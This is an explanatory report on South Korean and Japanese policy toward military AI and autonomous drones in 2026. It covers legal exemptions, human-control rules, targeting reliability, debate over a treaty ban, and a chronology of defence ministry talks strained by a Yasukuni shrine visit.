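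Such exemptions are common, and the European Union's AI Act has one. The word "solely" matters in South Korea because the defence ministry wants to adapt civilian AI quickly. A company that sells a language model to hospitals and the army would have to follow the South Korean act for its civilian product, but a separate version built only for the army could be exempt.

Additional Protocol I and ordinary military law still apply to military AI covered by the exemption. But South Korea's defence ministry does not appear to have published a review procedure as detailed as Japan's. Its planned Defence AI Act could provide one. The ministry could also write the promises South Korea made in Seoul and A Coruña into its purchasing rules, which would give manufacturers a reason to follow them.

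### A drone that loses its radio link

Neither government has published a precise definition of human control. Japan requires "human involvement" and rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, but does not specify how directly a person must be involved in an attack. Internationally, South Korea has endorsed human judgement and control, but its earlier defence plan set "full automation" as a final stage for unmanned systems without making clear whether that included the decision to fire.

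The difference would matter if jamming cut a drone's radio link while the drone was following a suspected military truck. Designers have to decide beforehand what the drone does next. The table shows how the two countries' rules would apply to this case, along with the draft description of a lethal autonomous weapon that the Geneva expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), had provisionally accepted by December 2025. The results are an interpretation of the rules, as neither government has ruled on such a case.

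| What the drone does without a link | Geneva draft description | Japan's guidelines | South Korea's domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off and flies home | Not an autonomous weapon | Probably acceptable | No published test |
| Completes a strike on a truck the operator has already chosen and approved | Probably not an autonomous weapon | High risk, but probably acceptable | No published test |
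| Attacks any truck that fits a description set before take-off | An autonomous weapon | High risk, and possibly forbidden | No published test |

The Geneva draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the target's parameters, so the term covers a drone that finds and attacks any truck matching an officer's description.

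Even after a person has chosen a truck and approved the strike, the drone may have to identify the target again. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. If it disappears under trees and two trucks come out, the drone has to determine which one the operator meant. A commander could reduce the risk of hitting the wrong truck by making the drone abandon the attack whenever it loses sight of the target, even briefly.

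The hardest case for Japan is a drone that attacks anything matching a description. Officials could treat an officer's choice of target type, area and time limit as enough human involvement, or they could require someone to approve each strike. The Geneva elements do not settle this either. Italy's delegate explained that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", so a South Korean and a Japanese official could both endorse those words and still disagree about whether to build the drone.

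### How reliable is AI at choosing targets?

The military argument for letting the drone continue is strong. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported that Ukraine was using drones that could steer themselves when jamming interfered with manual control, and that this autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Those figures measure whether drones reach their targets, not how often software chooses a lawful target, which is a much harder test.

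Even a small error rate can cause many mistakes when most of the vehicles in an area are civilian. Suppose software monitors 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It would flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so roughly half of its alerts would be wrong. A person who checks each alert may catch most of the errors, but nobody can check the alerts of a drone that has no radio link.

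Human checks also have limits. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were prone to trust it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Although the participants were members of the public rather than trained operators under fire, the result supports the A Coruña text's recommendation that personnel learn a system's limits before using it in operations.

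Evidence from recent wars is harder to interpret. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. Such harm can come from faulty software, old intelligence or a commander's willingness to accept civilian deaths. Outsiders cannot tell these causes apart without targeting records, which armed forces rarely release. Published research from 2025 and 2026 therefore gives no dependable error rate for AI targeting in combat.

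### The case for a ban and the two governments' reply

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC 2026). Under these rules, a drone that had lost its link to its operator would not be allowed to choose a person to attack, but it might be allowed to choose a tank if it met the treaty's other conditions.

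Supporters of a ban argue that a machine cannot be held responsible for a death. A wounded soldier on the ground, whom it is illegal to attack, may also look much like a soldier raising a rifle when seen through a camera. At the September meeting, Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret existing law in its own way. Campaigners want governments to act before armies depend on these weapons. According to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, the number of states supporting negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during an expert session in March 2026.

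South Korea and Japan reply that rules need the support of the major military powers to be effective. At the September meeting, Ichikawa (2026) called for norms that are "both universal and effective" and rules "that can command consensus". She also wanted the talks to stay within the CCW, which has 128 members. South Korea's delegate largely agreed, warning that separate efforts would weaken the result. Neither country asked for a binding treaty.

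Their argument has some merit, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out many of the leading developers of these weapons. But insisting on consensus lets Russia or any other member block a treaty indefinitely. Even an agreement among all 128 members would not bind North Korea, which has not joined the CCW.

Japan's record weakens its case for waiting. It joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions even though the United States, Russia and China did not. South Korea also stayed out of both, largely because of the threat from North Korea. The two countries would therefore have opposite precedents to follow if willing states negotiated a ban on some autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

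## What has happened to the AI cooperation since January 2026?

South Korean and Japanese defence officials had discussed AI by the end of June 2026, but neither ministry appears to have published what those discussions covered. In August Koizumi visited a war shrine in Tokyo, which soured relations between the two ministries for several weeks, though their officials kept meeting. In October the two countries' vice defence ministers agreed to push for cooperation on both AI and unmanned systems. The accounts of the meetings after June do not mention a specific joint project.

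The table lists the official meetings of 2026. "Nothing" means that the published account does not mention AI, though someone may have raised it at the meeting.

| Date | Who met | What they announced on AI | Unmanned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Defence ministers, in Yokosuka | Discussions to explore cooperation | Named |
| 5 February | Foreign ministry directors, in Tokyo | Regular meetings on civilian AI | Not named |
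| 8 April | Defence ministers, by video | Nothing | Not named |
| 7 May | Vice ministers of foreign affairs and defence, in Seoul | Nothing | Not named |
| 30 May | Defence ministers, in Singapore | Nothing | Not named |
| 28 June | Defence ministers, in Seoul | Discussions had taken place and would continue | Not named |
| 8 September | Vice defence ministers, in Seoul | Nothing | Not named |
| 15 September | Defence ministers, by video | Nothing | Not named |
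| 9 October | Vice defence ministers, in Tokyo | A push for cooperation and exchanges | Named |

### The foreign ministries' talks

Six days after the Yokosuka meeting, officials from the two foreign ministries met in Tokyo for their first working-level talks on AI. The talks followed a summit in September 2025 and a meeting that November of the two countries' joint committee on science and technology, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They did not originate in the defence ministers' promise, despite the timing.

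Shin Dong-min, director of South Korea's division for AI diplomacy, met Akira Kadomoto, director of a Japanese division for economic diplomacy strategy. They compared their countries' AI policies and discussed working together on international rules in forums including the UN, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan started the Hiroshima process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, to seek agreement on principles for advanced AI. They also discussed "Physical AI", AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles.

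Physical AI is the subject closest to unmanned systems. Steering a delivery robot around a pedestrian is much like steering a military supply vehicle around a tree, so civilian research could eventually help both armed forces. But the South Korean ministry mentioned no military use, and foreign ministries do not buy drones or control military data. The two directors agreed to meet regularly, which gives civilian AI a more settled forum than the defence ministers created for military AI.

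### A spring with other priorities

Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video for 35 minutes on 8 April. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, they discussed the conflict over Iran and North Korea's latest missile launches. The ministry's summary does not mention AI. Japan needed South Korean help to bring its citizens home at the time, which probably took priority over long-term research.

The next, more promising occasion came on 7 May, when senior officials from both countries' foreign and defence ministries met in Seoul. The two governments began these security talks in 1998 and have suspended and resumed them as relations changed, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, Japan hold 1st vice ministerial-level '2+2' security talks*. Directors general, who run bureaus within a ministry, led earlier rounds. After Lee and Takaichi met in January, the governments raised the talks to vice-ministerial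 level. Vice ministers can settle questions that directors general would have to refer to their superiors.

The agenda included North Korea and the Middle East, where a de facto blockade of the Strait of Hormuz threatened shipping. Each side also explained the direction of its security and defence policy, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. Officials may have raised AI and drones then, since both are prominent in the two countries' plans, but the Japanese summary mentions neither. The participants agreed to keep meeting regularly at the new level and to look for ways to strengthen cooperation.

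Ahn and Koizumi met again in Singapore on 30 May, during a regional security conference. They agreed to hold the rescue drill in June and to have officials arrange an early visit by Koizumi to South Korea. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's summary, they welcomed the active cooperation between their ministries since January. The summary gives no examples, so that cooperation might have included AI discussions.

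### What the ministers reported in June

Koizumi travelled to South Korea at the end of June. On 27 June Ahn took him to Wonju Air Base, home of the Black Eagles, and the ministers held formal talks in Seoul the next day. In their joint statement, which Japan's Ministry of Defense published in Japanese, they praised three achievements in particular: regular visits and meetings, the rescue drill, and discussions on AI between their defence authorities.

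That sentence is the main evidence that the ministries kept their January promise to talk. The discussions presumably took place between the Yokosuka meeting and 28 June, but neither ministry appears to have published the date, the subject or the rank of the participants.

None of the known meetings matches what Ahn and Koizumi described. They referred to defence authorities, but the February talks were between foreign ministries. The May talks included defence officials, but foreign ministry officials also took part, and the Japanese summary includes no discussion of AI. Most likely, officials below vice-ministerial level held one or more separate meetings, since the ministries normally announce meetings of vice ministers.

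The ministers' description could refer to a single hour in which officials presented their published AI policies to each other, which would have required almost no effort and little trust. It could equally refer to a series of workshops at which engineers compared how their software recognises ships, which could have been the start of a project.

The ministries might have good reasons to keep technical details secret, especially if officials discussed the weaknesses of particular systems, but a date and a list of participants would be much less sensitive. South Korea made the foreign ministries' February meeting checkable by publishing a few basic details: the names of the two directors, the subjects they covered and their intention to meet again.

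Koizumi nevertheless counted the AI discussions as part of the two countries' "tangible defense cooperation" when he spoke to reporters, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. "Tangible" describes the rescue drill better than the AI discussions, because both navies published which ships took part in the drill and what they practised, while the content of the discussions is unknown.

### From "discussions" to "exchanging views"

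The ministers also agreed to keep talking, though the official versions differ slightly. In the Japanese text, the two sides would continue "exchanging views" on AI and other fields of advanced science and technology. In the South Korean defence ministry's version, as Park quotes it, they would be "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors, including AI". The South Korean wording gives the talks a clearer purpose, but either version requires only that the two sides meet again.

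News reports again went further than the ministers. Park opens by claiming that the countries "will cooperate in developing" AI for defence, which neither official version supports. Bernama's *S. Korea, Japan Agree To Continue Defence Exchanges, Cooperation, Including In AI* (2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes an agreement to deepen exchanges and cooperation. Jeon (2026), in *South Korea, Japan defense chiefs reaffirm Korean Peninsula denuclearization at Seoul talks*, writes that the ministers agreed to "pursue cooperation" in advanced technology. According to a note on that article, AI translation services helped to produce it, so its choice of verb is weak evidence of what the ministers agreed.

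A more noticeable change is that in June the ministers did not mention unmanned systems or space, which they had named in January. They may have just shortened the list, since in January they had offered both as examples of advanced technology, alongside AI, and the June reference to "other" fields is broad enough to include them. Or officials may have discussed only AI by then, so the ministers had nothing to report on the rest.

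South Korea was still interested in drones, since Ahn had announced his drone policy two days earlier. But the policy promised to use only South Korean components, which left less for Japan to contribute. The omission alone does not show that either government had dropped the subject.

Koizumi told reporters that the ministries had agreed to discuss cooperation on defence equipment and technology, but this agreement does not appear in the joint statement. Those talks could become more important than the ones on AI because they could lead to joint development or sales. The plan may have been too preliminary for a joint text, or South Korea may not have wanted to endorse it in writing while Japan was also pressing for an agreement on military supplies. Either way, Koizumi's remarks are weaker evidence of a shared commitment than a sentence in the joint statement would be.

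The rest of the visit focused more on trust than on technology. Koizumi and Ahn talked with students at a South Korean defence research institute, which opened on a Sunday for them, and then played table tennis as a team against some of the students. Ahn also gave Koizumi framed articles from a South Korean military newspaper about visits to the country by his father, the former prime minister Junichiro Koizumi. The elder Koizumi is also remembered in the region for visiting Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, and his son went there seven weeks after the meeting with Ahn.

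### Why a visit to a shrine caused a dispute

Yasukuni is a Shinto shrine in central Tokyo, founded in 1869 to honour people who died fighting for the emperor. It holds no graves, but its priests keep a register of almost 2.5 million names and worship the dead as spirits. Most were ordinary soldiers and sailors, many of them conscripts. In 1978 the priests secretly added 14 wartime leaders whom the Allies had tried as Class A war criminals, meaning they were accused of planning or waging aggressive war.

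The register also includes about 21,000 Koreans who died in Japanese service during the colonial period. Some of their families have asked the shrine to remove the names, but it refuses, saying it cannot separate one spirit from the others. For the same reason, a visitor cannot honour only the ordinary soldiers. Japanese politicians who visit usually say they are mourning people who gave their lives for the country, as leaders do elsewhere. The South Korean and Chinese governments see the visits as a sign that Japan does not regret the war.

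The shrine has been a private religious organisation since 1946, so a minister who prays there is not taking part in a state ceremony. That distinction matters little abroad. Junichiro Koizumi outraged China when he visited as prime minister in 2006, according to the Associated Press report *Japan's defense chief visits shrine*, which The Korea Times published in 2026.

His son, Shinjiro Koizumi, prayed at Yasukuni on 15 August 2026, the anniversary of Japan's surrender. He had often gone on that date before, but this time he was defence minister, and Japan was expanding its armed forces and trying to export more weapons. He did not explain the visit to the journalists waiting there. Japanese media had reported that Takaichi would stay away, despite her past promises to go, partly to preserve good relations with South Korea. Her caution shows that the government knew a visit could damage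 those relations.

South Korea protested the same day. Its foreign ministry deplored the "anachronistic and historically oblivious acts" of Japanese leaders who had visited the shrine or sent offerings, according to The Korea Times' *Korea denounces Japanese officials' visits to Yasukuni Shrine* (2026). It called on them to show remorse through their actions, which it described as a foundation for "future-oriented" relations. In January, Ahn and Koizumi had instead used that phrase to set such questions aside.

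The defence ministry protested separately. Kim Hak-jo, its director general for international policy, summoned Japan's defence attaché in Seoul, Takeshi Nagayoshi, to complain about Koizumi's visit in particular. Defence attachés handle an embassy's contacts with the host country's military, so the complaint went through one of the channels the two ministries also use to cooperate.

### Koizumi stays away from Seoul

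The Seoul Defense Dialogue, the annual conference where the ministers first mentioned AI cooperation in 2025, opened on 7 September. South Korea's defence ministry had invited Japan, according to the US edition of Herald Business (2026), and many people had expected Koizumi to attend. Three days before the opening, sources told Yonhap that he would not. His exact reason was unclear, though the shrine visit may have affected the decision, according to The Korea Herald's *Japan's defense minister to skip annual security dialogue in Seoul* (2026).

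Staying away would have made sense for both governments. Ahn would have found it awkward to welcome Koizumi warmly three weeks after his own ministry protested, and a cold reception would have spoiled the friendly image the two men had spent the year creating.

Japan sent Atsushi Ando, its vice minister of defence for international affairs, instead. On 8 September he met Lee Doo-hee, the South Korean vice defence minister, who had also taken part in the May talks. The two discussed regional security, their countries' defence cooperation and trilateral cooperation with the United States, according to the Japanese defence ministry's summary, *Vice Minister Ando’s Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2026). The summary does not mention AI.

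In South Korea, The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026) also led with cooperation with the United States. The two defence ministries had just quarrelled, but this was a safe subject because both governments needed US cooperation regardless of what they thought of each other.

Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video a week later. Ahn, who was about to leave office, expressed condolences for a July earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and spoke of the trust the two countries had built during his tenure. They agreed that defence cooperation should rest on "mutual understanding", according to The Korea Herald's *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation* (2026), which attributes the recent strain in relations to the shrine visit. The article does not mention AI.

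This dispute did less visible damage than the one over refuelling in November 2025. The main known effect in 2026 was that a meeting between the ministers did not take place. Their deputies met instead, just over three weeks after the shrine visit. The difference may be partly luck, because in November South Korea had a naval drill and a band visit scheduled that it could cancel, whereas in August the rescue drill was already over.

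South Korea has protested against visits to Yasukuni by Japanese defence ministers without always breaking off practical work. Minoru Kihara went there as defence minister in August 2024, two months after he had helped settle the radar dispute, and the two navies still trained together that November. Talks between officials are also easier to continue than a naval drill, since they can take place with little publicity.

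### A new minister and the October talks

On 22 September President Lee approved the appointment of Kang Shin-chul as defence minister, according to The Korea Times' *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees* (2026). Kang replaced Ahn, who had negotiated every agreement with Koizumi since the previous autumn. Ahn and Koizumi had met in person three times in 2026, and much of the publicity about their cooperation had centred on their friendship, so the change of minister was a useful test of whether the plans depended on it.

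Some officials below them had also changed. Koji Kano held Ando's post when the vice ministers met in May, according to the Japanese attendance list. Lee Doo-hee, however, represented South Korea at the May, September and October talks.

Lee travelled to Tokyo on 8 October for a two-day visit at Ando's invitation. He paid a courtesy call on Koizumi and held talks with Ando. The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026) reports, citing South Korea's defence ministry, that the two vice ministers agreed to "push for" defence cooperation and exchanges in advanced fields such as AI and unmanned systems. The fields named again included unmanned systems but still omitted space.

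On its face, this was the strongest official wording of the year, because the vice ministers agreed in October to push for cooperation, while the ministers had agreed in January only to discuss whether and how to cooperate. Vice ministers also supervise much of a ministry's daily work, so they are well placed to turn such a promise into instructions for their staff.

But the October wording comes from a news agency's English translation of South Korea's account of the talks, while the January wording comes from a text that both ministers issued. South Korea's account of the Yokosuka meeting had also sounded more ambitious than the joint statement. "Exchanges" could mean only visits by officials or researchers. The vice ministers do not appear to have announced a project, a budget or a date for further AI talks. The safest reading is therefore that they reaffirmed the January plan and confirmed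 that it still included unmanned systems.

Lee and Ando put AI on the agenda even though they met less than two months after the shrine visit and less than three weeks after Kang's appointment. That timing is better evidence of commitment than the wording. Kang also takes over the promise of yearly ministerial visits, which will first be tested under him in 2027.
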